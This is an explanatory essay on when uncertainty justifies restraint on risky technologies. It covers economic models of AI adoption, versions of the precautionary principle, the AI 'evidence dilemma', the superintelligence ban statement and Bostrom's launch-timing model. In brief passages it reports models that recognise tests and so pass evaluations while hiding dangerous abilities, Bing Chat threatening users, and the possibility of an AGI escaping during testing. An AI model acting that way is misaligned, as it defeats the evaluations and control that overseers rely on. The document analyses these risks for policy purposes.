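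Economists most often use utility functions with constant relative risk aversion *γ*. At consumption *x*, these have prudence (*γ* + 1)/*x* and absolute risk aversion *γ*/*x*, so the condition reduces to *γ* < 1. A person with a *γ* of 1 is indifferent to an even bet that would double or halve their consumption, so the prospect of learning makes people more careful today only if they would want to take such a bet. Economists often assume a *γ* of 1 or more, and above 1 the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more of the suspect good now.

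The result compares a society that expects information with one that doesn't. Both may need to restrict a toxic good severely, but the model does not settle whether they do. Gollier and colleagues describe their condition as "quite restrictive but plausible". They also found that adding an irreversibility constraint leaves the analysis basically the same, so the permanence of the damage does not restore the simple argument.

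Their model differs from the wilderness case, in which developing a valley affects the future by removing an option. Consuming a toxic good also leaves damage that people will have to absorb whatever they choose later. The payoff example resembles the valley, since the developer either builds or doesn't. A technology whose harm accumulates with the amount in use is closer to the toxic good. Precaution can be irreversible too. As the economist Charles Kolstad observed in 1996, a firm that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is slight can't instantly undo the investment. In a book chapter on option value, Gollier and Treich accept that irreversibility favours flexibility, but say that these other effects give the advice to preserve more flexibility under greater uncertainty a "weak economic basis".

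### Learning by waiting

In all these calculations, information arrives while people wait. The recent economic models of how fast to adopt AI differ mainly on whether that would happen with AI.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and they will suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. The model assumes that society can learn about the danger while it waits to adopt the technology, because every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, however few sectors have switched.

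A planner should switch a sector to the new technology when the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the current chance of disaster, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the value of what it would then lose. Sectors with little to lose should switch first, and the others should follow as confidence in the technology grows. Adoption typically starts slowly and then speeds up. Private firms adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

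To illustrate this, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of disaster at 20 per cent. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, half of the sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8 per cent.

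A technology's being better can be a reason to wait longer before adopting it, because it does more damage when it goes wrong. Most of the benefits of a fast-improving technology also lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of them. This reasoning applies only when the damage is large. If a disaster would do less damage in a sector than the value the technology produces there, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

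The figures of 40 and 60 years are much weaker evidence than the general pattern. In the illustration, the two technologies start equally productive, so switching gains nothing at first, and after 40 years the slower version of the new technology is only about 27 per cent ahead. The other growth rate, 3.8 per cent, is just below the 4 per cent at which the planner discounts the future, so a lasting loss has about seven times the weight it has at 2.6 per cent. Generative AI has spread through many industries within a few years, which suggests that its users saw larger immediate gains than those in the illustration.

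### Learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman assumed, for simplicity, that learning doesn't depend on adoption, but noted that early adoption might teach people more or might increase the risk. Gans (2025) assumes the opposite in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. He argues that if regulators can discover harm only by watching people use AI, learning generally favours faster adoption.

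The version Gans presented in April 2024 has two periods. Full adoption of AI brings a benefit *b* in each period and, if AI is harmful, also causes a larger damage *d*. The probability that AI is harmful is *μ*. If it is, the planner's chance of finding out by the end of the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so the planner learns nothing without some adoption.

When adoption is reversible, the planner can adopt AI everywhere and withdraw it if harm appears. This is better than never adopting it if

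*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0,

where *δ* is the weight on the second period. Take invented values of 1 for the benefit, 4 for the damage and 0.9 for the weight. Without any chance to learn, the planner should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. With learning by use, adoption is worthwhile up to about 39 per cent, because a bad first period would at least show the planner when to stop.

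When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning can slow it down or speed it up, depending on how likely the planner initially thinks harm is. With the same values, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent would adopt AI everywhere if there were nothing to learn. The prospect of learning cuts the best first-period share to about 69 per cent, because it is worth protecting part of the economy from a possible mistake. A planner who puts the chance at 26 per cent would adopt nothing if there were nothing to learn, but should adopt AI in about 47 per cent of the economy to find out whether it is harmful.

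The disagreement is therefore partly about which harms people have in mind. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in *Economic Policy*, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Nobody can observe in a laboratory how a whole school system adjusts to AI. Laboratory tests are more useful for products such as medicines, which behave in much the same way outside the laboratory. Gans chose harms with precedents in earlier waves of information technology and mostly set catastrophic ones aside, so his result gives little reason to deploy a system to find out whether it could cause a disaster.

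A limited trial can sometimes replace full adoption. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause while people can still limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use any trial results to approve or withdraw the system. Such a trial is informative only if harm at a small scale resembles harm at a large one.

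### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a developer raises the level of a technology over time and can never lower it. Information may come from reaching a higher level, from the passage of time, or from both together, as when a side effect of large-scale use takes years to appear. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator but is more eager to proceed, because it gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure.

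They conclude that the regulator should set an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, based on what the regulator has learned so far. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now. The developer may go more slowly, and pays no tax below the limit.

This rule gives the best guaranteed result whatever the developer privately knows. The developer is more eager to proceed than society is, so any private information that deters it should worry society too. If the developer chooses to slow down because of that information, society does at least as well as if the regulator controlled the developer directly. The regulator also has no reason to replace the limit with a different rule later, whatever happens, so it doesn't need to commit to the limit in advance. Among rules with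 the same guarantee, only the adaptive limit has this property.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, considers only learning by use and arrives at a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experiments. If people also learn as time passes, the regulator has a reason to set a lower cap this year than next year. The technology itself may also become safer over time, for example through safety research or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive limit is still the best rule in that case, provided the regulator accounts for this progress when setting the cap.

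The theorems describe what a good rule looks like but don't specify how fast anyone should go. Such a rule protects society against a developer's hidden knowledge and different priorities, but not against the regulator's own mistaken beliefs. A regulator who wrongly thinks a disaster is nearly impossible will set the cap too high. The model also contains only one developer and assumes the regulator can enforce the cap, which would be much harder with competing laboratories in several countries.

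### Which premise fails for which technology

For software that a single firm can switch off, the weak premise in the case for waiting is usually that the harm is permanent. If withdrawing a faulty program repairs most of the damage, a long delay is hard to defend. But such software can become harder to withdraw as it spreads. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up language models even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

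The case for waiting assumes that people will learn enough in the meantime, which is doubtful for social media and other technologies whose effects depend on how millions of people respond. Particle colliders had a milder form of this problem, since some of the safety evidence came only from running the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC).

Waiting to learn more helps only if someone can act on the lesson, which is least likely where many rivals can build the same technology. A laboratory that pauses while its competitors continue may learn that the technology is dangerous just as one of them releases it. For technologies that would relieve a present danger, such as the war in the case of the Manhattan Project, the main objection to waiting is the harm that continues during the delay. Waiting another year for safety data on a vaccine during an epidemic may lead to more deaths than the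 data could prevent.

All four premises hold better for mirror life than for most technologies. A self-reproducing mirror organism might be impossible to recall, and researchers can study much of the danger without making one. Waiting also gives up fairly little, since mirror molecules alone could yield some of the hoped-for drugs. The weakest premise is that people will be able to act on what they learn, because every laboratory has to show restraint.

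No single one of these descriptions fits advanced AI. Its effects on schools or jobs may appear only once people use it, but developers can test for some dangerous abilities before release. Advocates of delay worry most about a lasting loss of human control, which withdrawing the product could not reverse. People can safely learn about that danger through use only if smaller, recoverable failures come first.

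## How much evidence should justify restraint

If a technology could do permanent harm, proof of the harm may come too late to prevent it. A government may then have to choose between acting on weaker evidence and not acting at all, so it needs a standard for how weak that evidence can be. Courts, for example, convict people of crimes only on proof beyond reasonable doubt but settle most civil disputes on the balance of probabilities, largely because wrongly imprisoning someone is worse than wrongly ordering them to pay a debt. For dangerous technologies, the best-known attempts at a standard are versions of the precautionary principle, which allow or require protective action before anyone has proved harm.

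### Versions of the precautionary principle

Every version of the precautionary principle has three parts: how bad the possible harm has to be, how strong the evidence for it has to be, and what people should do in response. Two people who both support the principle may disagree about all three.

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations Earth Summit, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for ..." cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This rules out an excuse for inaction much like the one Britain's agriculture ministry used over BSE. But the declaration doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and a government can still decline to act by arguing that a measure costs too much.

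The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) is far stricter. Anyone proposing an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature has to show that the benefits outweigh the potential damage, and "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". This amounts to demanding proof of safety. Nobody fully understands the effects of a new technology, so the rule would block most of the new technologies it covered.

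The philosophers Carter and Peterson treat the precautionary principle as a decision rule, which states when action is rationally required, but note that there is no standard reading of it as a rule. In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) report the common complaint that current formulations are too vague to guide decisions. This complaint applies more to Rio than to the Charter, whose wording is clear enough but very hard to comply with.

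### When to avoid the worst outcome

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to make the principle more precise in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Followed everywhere, maximin would keep people from ever crossing a road. Gardiner took three conditions from John Rawls's political philosophy to confine it to suitable cases:

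1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.

He also required that the outcomes be realistic possibilities, so that nobody can trigger the rule by inventing a disaster.

Mirror life meets these conditions fairly well. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a mirror bacterium would spread, and mirror molecules alone could supply some of the hoped-for benefits. Advanced AI fits the second condition poorly, because many people care deeply about the medical and economic gains it might bring. The requirement of realism is also harder to apply than it looks, because it is itself a standard of evidence. The physicists who argued over black holes at the Large Hadron Collider disagreed partly about whether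 those black holes met it.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's rule matches people's intuitions, even in the environmental cases he had in mind. It describes several precautionary practices from navigation and argues that nobody can rank them from weak to strong. For instance, a ship's captain can post a lookout or carry more lifeboats, and neither is a stronger version of the other. If the argument is right, calling Rio weak and the Charter strong hides differences in the kind of response each requires.

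Gardiner's first condition has also been challenged. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a tendency to give bad outcomes extra weight is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. On this view, people could have reason to be cautious even when they knew the odds, and could give the worst case more weight without ignoring other outcomes.

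### Does a strict rule forbid everything?

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, including restraint, because regulation also creates risks. Banning genetically modified crops might leave more people hungry, and closing nuclear power stations might mean burning more coal. If an unproven threat is enough to forbid an action, these risks are enough to forbid the restrictions too. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice vivid new dangers more readily than familiar ones.

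Gardiner's conditions are one reply, since his rule applies only when people can live with the worst result of being cautious. Daniel Steel gives another in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires a precaution to be proportionate to the harm and the evidence, and he divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement. In Steel's climate policy example, scientists can describe a plausible mechanism by which continued emissions would lead to catastrophe, but nobody has described a comparable one for a moderate carbon tax, so a rule that requires a plausible mechanism supports the tax without also forbidding it.

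Sunstein's objection therefore works against the Charter but not against every version of the precautionary principle that sets a real standard of evidence. It still applies when there is equally good evidence that either action or restraint could lead to catastrophe. Steel's test then selects neither, and people have to compare the sizes and probabilities of the two dangers as best they can. Sunstein accepts a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for the worst risks, so he and his critics disagree less than his attack on the strict rule suggests.

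### The cost of each kind of error

How much evidence to demand depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Philosophers of science call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid weighing this risk, because no evidence makes a hypothesis certain and someone has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. In his example, people should want much better evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

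| Error | What it costs | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| Restraining a technology that is safe | The benefits, and relief from any present danger the technology would have reduced | Mainly its developers, since other people rarely miss what they never had |
| Allowing a technology that is dangerous | The harm, which may be permanent and may fall on people who had no say | Nearly everyone, but perhaps too late |

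Let *C* be the benefit lost by restraining a safe technology and *L* the loss from allowing a dangerous one. If restraint prevents the whole loss, it is the better choice when the probability of danger, *p*, satisfies

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

With the benefit of 10 and loss of 100 from the earlier examples, the threshold is one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. If the loss is 1,000, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent. The threshold reaches zero only if restraint forgoes no benefit or the loss is infinite, so demanding outright proof of safety makes sense only under one of those assumptions.

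The threshold also determines how strong new evidence has to be. If people start with a 5 per cent chance of danger and a possible loss of 100, they should switch to restraint after seeing evidence that is 1.9 times as likely to appear if the technology is dangerous as if it is safe, which is fairly weak evidence. If the loss is 1,000, the initial 5 per cent is already above the threshold, so the burden of proof moves to the developer. To justify going ahead, the developer would need evidence about 5.3 times as likely to appear if the technology is safe as if it is dangerous.

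A restriction that gives up less of a technology's benefits needs less evidence to justify it. Suppose a duty to report test results gives up 1 per cent of the benefits, or 0.1, and prevents only 5 per cent of a loss of 100. The duty is worth imposing if the chance of danger is above 2 per cent. Evidence that puts the chance at 5 per cent would therefore justify the reporting duty but not a ban.

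Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and leave the value judgements to decision-makers. But scientists make some of these judgements before they have a probability to report, as Heather Douglas showed in 2000 using studies of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Counting the borderline cases as tumours leads to more false alarms but fewer missed dangers. AI testers face a similar choice when a model partly succeeds at a dangerous task.

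### The evidence dilemma in AI

Policymakers have to choose between the risk of acting too early on AI and the risk of acting too late before they have much evidence about either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this an "evidence dilemma". It warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence might leave society unprepared, or even make the danger impossible to reduce if capabilities improved suddenly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) added that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

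Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma partly to gaps in science. Developers cannot always predict how a newly trained model will behave, and some models can now tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected. When a model recognises its test, a pass offers little reassurance, because a dangerous model would pass almost as often as a safe one. Standard tests can also miss harms that appear in use. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, models adjusted to sound warm made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, but scored about the same on the usual tests.

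Secrecy is another cause, because developers disclose little about what data they trained a model on or what went wrong during development. They also often have more capable systems in house than the ones they sell. Better evidence would not remove every obstacle, because a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful rival, and major legislation takes years while the best systems improve from month to month.

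*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the worst harms call for precaution, because prevention has to be planned before they happen. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system as good as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper came from Google DeepMind, one of the companies trying to build such systems. It prepares for risks before they appear likely, but only where its researchers can foresee how the necessary capabilities might arise. It leaves new risks from superintelligence to later research.

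This resembles Gardiner's requirement of realism, except that here a developer decides which dangers are realistic enough to work on. Shah and colleagues defend their choice by assuming that AI capabilities will not jump far ahead without a large increase in computing power or research effort. They therefore expect testing to reveal their mistakes as they go. If the assumption is wrong, the risks they put off working on could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

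### Should AI policy wait for evidence?

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 web article by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers commit heavily. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that year on the similar grounds that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science.

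Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from getting the evidence they need to meet it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it, so outside researchers could not learn from the failure. Harms that are easy to measure also get more attention than subtle or unprecedented ones. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions made engineers less attentive to warnings before the launch that destroyed it.

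Casper and colleagues also see a familiar delaying tactic in calls for more evidence. They print a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing the California bill next to tobacco testimony from 1965 and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and ask readers to tell them apart. The resemblance is a reason to ask who benefits from delay, and they point out that five of the web article's 17 authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. But the resemblance doesn't show that the letter was wrong. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, while the California bill concerned disasters that had not happened. The ozone layer is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted the damage from CFCs before they detected it.

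Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation governs how they do it, much as food law can ban an ingredient or require a label. They grant that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 process measures, including a register of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of these fully in place, while Britain and the United States each had one, a government AI institute.

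Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that could later count against them in court, so purely voluntary documentation rewards companies that leave dangers unrecorded. If every developer has to keep records that courts can compare, careless developers face more legal risk.

A few months later, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as rely on it. Where experts disagree about a class of risks, the paper suggests that policymakers look for ways to speed up the research. The consensus document from the Singapore AI Safety Institute also calls on leading developers to report in ways that generate evidence. The two sides now differ little on such low-burden measures, as the calculation of the two errors would predict.

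Neither side says how much evidence would justify a ban. Reporting rules help only if officials can understand the reports and act on them. A government may learn from a developer's report that a system is dangerous but have no power to stop its release, and if the release can't be reversed, the government will have no good way to use that evidence.

### Waiting for scientific consensus

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, released its Statement on Superintelligence (*Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Bloomberg, 2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports the work and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*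 (Hardin, 2026), the institute's own announcement, reports that 64 per cent of Americans in an accompanying poll thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on its safety. The signatories include Daron Acemoglu, who modelled the slow adoption of risky technologies, and Frank Wilczek, who helped to review the safety of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC).

Under the precautionary principle, the harm in the statement is human extinction or loss of control, the response is a prohibition, and the burden of proof lies with the developers. The signatories differ about how strict the statement is. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description is milder than the text he signed, which would also require most scientists to be convinced that the measures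 were adequate.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to making the ban last until somebody proved safety. According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, Ball could not see how existing research would continue under such a rule, and he thought that enforcing it would take a global body with dangerous powers. His argument is an instance of Sunstein's objection. By Steel's test, supporters of the ban need to show that the evidence for its worst result, a tyrannical enforcer, is weaker than the evidence for the danger they want to prevent.

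Several people answered Ball. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters did not first have to define "child" or "labour". Another respondent pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without concentrating power. thezvi, who signed, thought a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development for the next few years. These answers are reasons to accept the statement as an expression of what people want, but they are less useful to an official who has to decide which experiments it forbids.

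The statement also doesn't specify who would declare a consensus. Bengio and colleagues drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries, so governments can assemble a suitable group. But that group's task was to summarise evidence without recommending policy. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes giving the leading role to one of the field's largest research conferences. According to Casper and colleagues, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at that conference in 2023. They also cite a study in which most academic computer scientists had at some time worked for or taken money from large technology companies. Excluding everyone with such ties would remove much of the expertise, as it would have done when CERN reviewed its own collider.

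A "broad" consensus could mean 60 per cent of experts or 95. Companies that employ many of the experts might reach a low threshold too easily, while a few determined sceptics could use a high one to block development indefinitely. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* says any consensus is likely to be difficult because the field is so divided, but that policymakers can create the conditions for a serious attempt.

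Whether anyone could meet the condition depends on what scientists would have to agree on. The prohibition would be permanent if they had to agree that superintelligence is certain to be safe, which thezvi doubts anyone can prove. He would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other technologies. Physicists at RHIC reached broad agreement of this kind before the first collision, but they had evidence from cosmic rays, which had already caused similar collisions many times. No comparable record exists for superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that even present systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

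So the condition can't be met for now, but that doesn't make it unreasonable. The condition would be more useful if the signatories said what evidence would satisfy them, since researchers could then try to produce that evidence and would know when they had failed.

### A ban on artificial suffering

A harder case is a danger that science may never be able to confirm or rule out. *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher of mind, fears that conscious machines could suffer and might one day greatly outnumber humans. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to every kind of hardware, so the risk cannot yet be calculated. He considers it unethical to take such a large risk without being able to calculate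 it.

He admits that there may still be no conscious machines centuries from now. He calls this state of knowledge "epistemic indeterminacy", meaning that people know neither that artificial consciousness will come nor that it never will. Physicists studying atmospheric ignition could at least name the measurement they lacked. A machine trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any, and philosophers disagree about whether any outside measurement could show that a system is conscious.

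Metzinger tries to make progress without a complete theory by listing four conditions he thinks suffering requires. A system has to be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, be in states that it experiences as bad, and be unable to recognise those states as mere representations. If he is right, engineers could prevent suffering by reliably blocking any one of these conditions. This helps only if they can tell from the outside that a condition is missing. They could look for a self-model in a system's design, but to decide whether that model is conscious, they would again face the question of how to detect consciousness.

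*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that the argument for a ban is unsound as it stands because it commits a category error common in discussions of AI. If the concept of suffering doesn't apply to machines, a ban would protect nobody. But whether the concept applies is also a philosophical question that no experiment has settled. Someone who is 90 per cent convinced that it doesn't should still think there is some chance that the harm is real.

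The ban's use of the word "knowingly" makes it hard to apply. A company with no theory of consciousness may not know that it is risking consciousness, in which case the ban mainly covers the few laboratories that study the subject on purpose, which are also the most likely to notice an accident elsewhere. If the word covers every developer who has heard the argument, the ban could extend to most advanced AI, and the losses would be enormous. Metzinger himself warns that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to create it.

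The ban also rests on a value judgement. Metzinger gives preventing suffering priority over increasing happiness, so the happy lives machines might have had are only a weak reason against the ban. Someone who weighs the two equally would see a real loss in the first row of the table of errors and ask for more evidence before banning anything.

Jonathan Birch proposes a milder rule in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). If there is a realistic possibility that a system can feel, people should consider precautions in proportion to the risk, and panels of ordinary citizens should help to decide what is proportionate. This rule lowers the standard of evidence without prescribing particular precautions, and Birch accepts that the decision will depend partly on values.

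Metzinger would let the ban end early or continue beyond 2050, depending on what people learn. If they learn nothing decisive, the case for it will depend mostly on how much people would have to give up. Slight evidence could justify a ban on deliberately building conscious machines, because most people have little desire for what it would prohibit. Banning every system that might turn out to be conscious would require far stronger grounds than anyone now has.

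## The arguments that uncertainty is not a reason for restraint

Opponents of restraint usually have in mind technologies that people would miss far more than conscious machines. They argue that delay leads to deaths, that a lack of progress is also dangerous, that nobody can estimate the risks well enough to act on them, or that someone else will do the work anyway.

### Delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, launching it earlier would save many people who would die during a delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient will die without surgery, whereas someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe. A better surgeon might become available later, but the patient may die first.

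Bostrom turns the comparison into a model, starting with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average living person another 40 years. With it, he assumes that everyone would face the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 more years. If *p* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people longer lives on average when

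(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *p* is below about 97 per cent. This depends heavily on the size of the prize. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

He then lets safety improve with time. Researchers remove a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and people keep dying at the usual rate until the launch. Let *m*₀ be the death rate before the launch (1/40 a year), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), *p*₀ the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. If the launch happens at time *t*, people can expect to live another

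(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

years. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. The total is highest if people launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is about 19 per cent. At that point, another year of work would remove about 2 percentage points of risk, but about 2 per cent of people would die during that year who would have survived an immediate launch.

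The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how the best delay before launch depends on the pace of safety work. If the risk today is 50 per cent and safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it removes half the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 3.9 years. If it removes only 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

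Bostrom next changes what people are assumed to want. With 10 per cent safety progress a year, the best delays are:

| What the model includes | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3 per cent a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same discount, and life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
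| Both of these, and each extra year is worth less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting makes people more willing to delay the launch, because most of the benefit lies centuries away, while a failed launch would kill them now. A better life after the launch makes them less willing to wait.

These adjustments matter much more when safety work is slow. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, adding the discount rate changes the best plan from launching at once to waiting 29 years. Doubling the quality of life changes it back to launching at once, and including the declining value of extra years then changes it to waiting 4.4 years. For that last adjustment, Bostrom uses a relative risk aversion of 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. At 1 or more, a common assumption for consumption, his formula would rule out an immediate launch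 at any level of risk, because it would give instant death infinitely low utility. That is a quirk of the formula, but it shows how much the acceptable risk in the model depends on this number.

### Move fast, then pause

Bostrom bases his practical advice on a version of his model in which safety research advances rapidly once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, then yields diminishing returns. He assumes this because researchers can study only weaker systems before AGI is built, but afterwards they can test AGI itself and use it to help with safety work.

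Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build AGI quickly and then take time before deploying it. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, the rate rises to 70 per cent a year for about four months, drops to 25 per cent for a year and then falls further. If the risk today is 50 per cent, the best pause between building AGI and deploying it is 1.3 years. If it is 20 per cent, the best pause is under four months. If the risk is 20 per cent and developers could also build AGI sooner, the best plan would be to build it immediately and deploy it 1.3 years from now, 3.7 years ahead of the default date.

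Bostrom gives reasons to expect the burst of safety progress but no measurements of it, and without it there is much less reason to hurry. His model also places the AI catastrophe at the moment of deployment, which rules out an AGI escaping or reaching people who would misuse it while researchers are still testing it. Bostrom considers that near-AGI systems might raise the general death rate, for instance by spreading bioweapons, and treats this as a reason for a shorter pause, but a danger that begins when the system exists is also a reason not to rush to build it.

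A late pause also requires developers to be able to stop. As part of his case for restraint, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats the capacity to hold back AI development when it becomes too dangerous as a separate need, alongside progress on safety and good evaluation of risk, in *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* (2025). Bostrom's model assumes this capacity, but he thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which leaves little room for even his shorter pauses unless rivals pause too.

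### Whose lives count

All these versions count only people alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations to later work. The choice is surprising because he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile for the sake of future people if they make extinction less likely.

A reader who commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that its simple model treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies exactly like the certain death of 97 per cent of people, because the average number of years lived is the same. Most people would find the certain death of 97 per cent monstrous, but anyone who cares about future generations should think the 97 per cent chance of extinction is even worse, because the other outcome would at least leave survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model shows when a launch would raise life expectancy,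 and that it would be misleading to infer from it what risk is acceptable.

The reader also reran the model for people who would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent safety progress, the best launch date moves from 8 months to 11 years away. By the formula above, the risk at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. These people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

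A simpler model that Binder published in 2021, and that Bostrom cites, counts only the survival of humanity. Let *h* be the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. People should then launch when the risk from AI has fallen to

*h* / (*h* + *r*).

If *h* is 0.1 per cent and safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is about 1 per cent. A risk of 20 per cent takes 29 years to fall that far, compared with 8 months in Bostrom's model. The formulas are nearly the same, but Bostrom's background danger is the 2.5 per cent of people who die each year, while Binder's is the 0.1 per cent chance each year that everyone dies. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and how fast safety research is progressing, but disagree by decades about when to launch.

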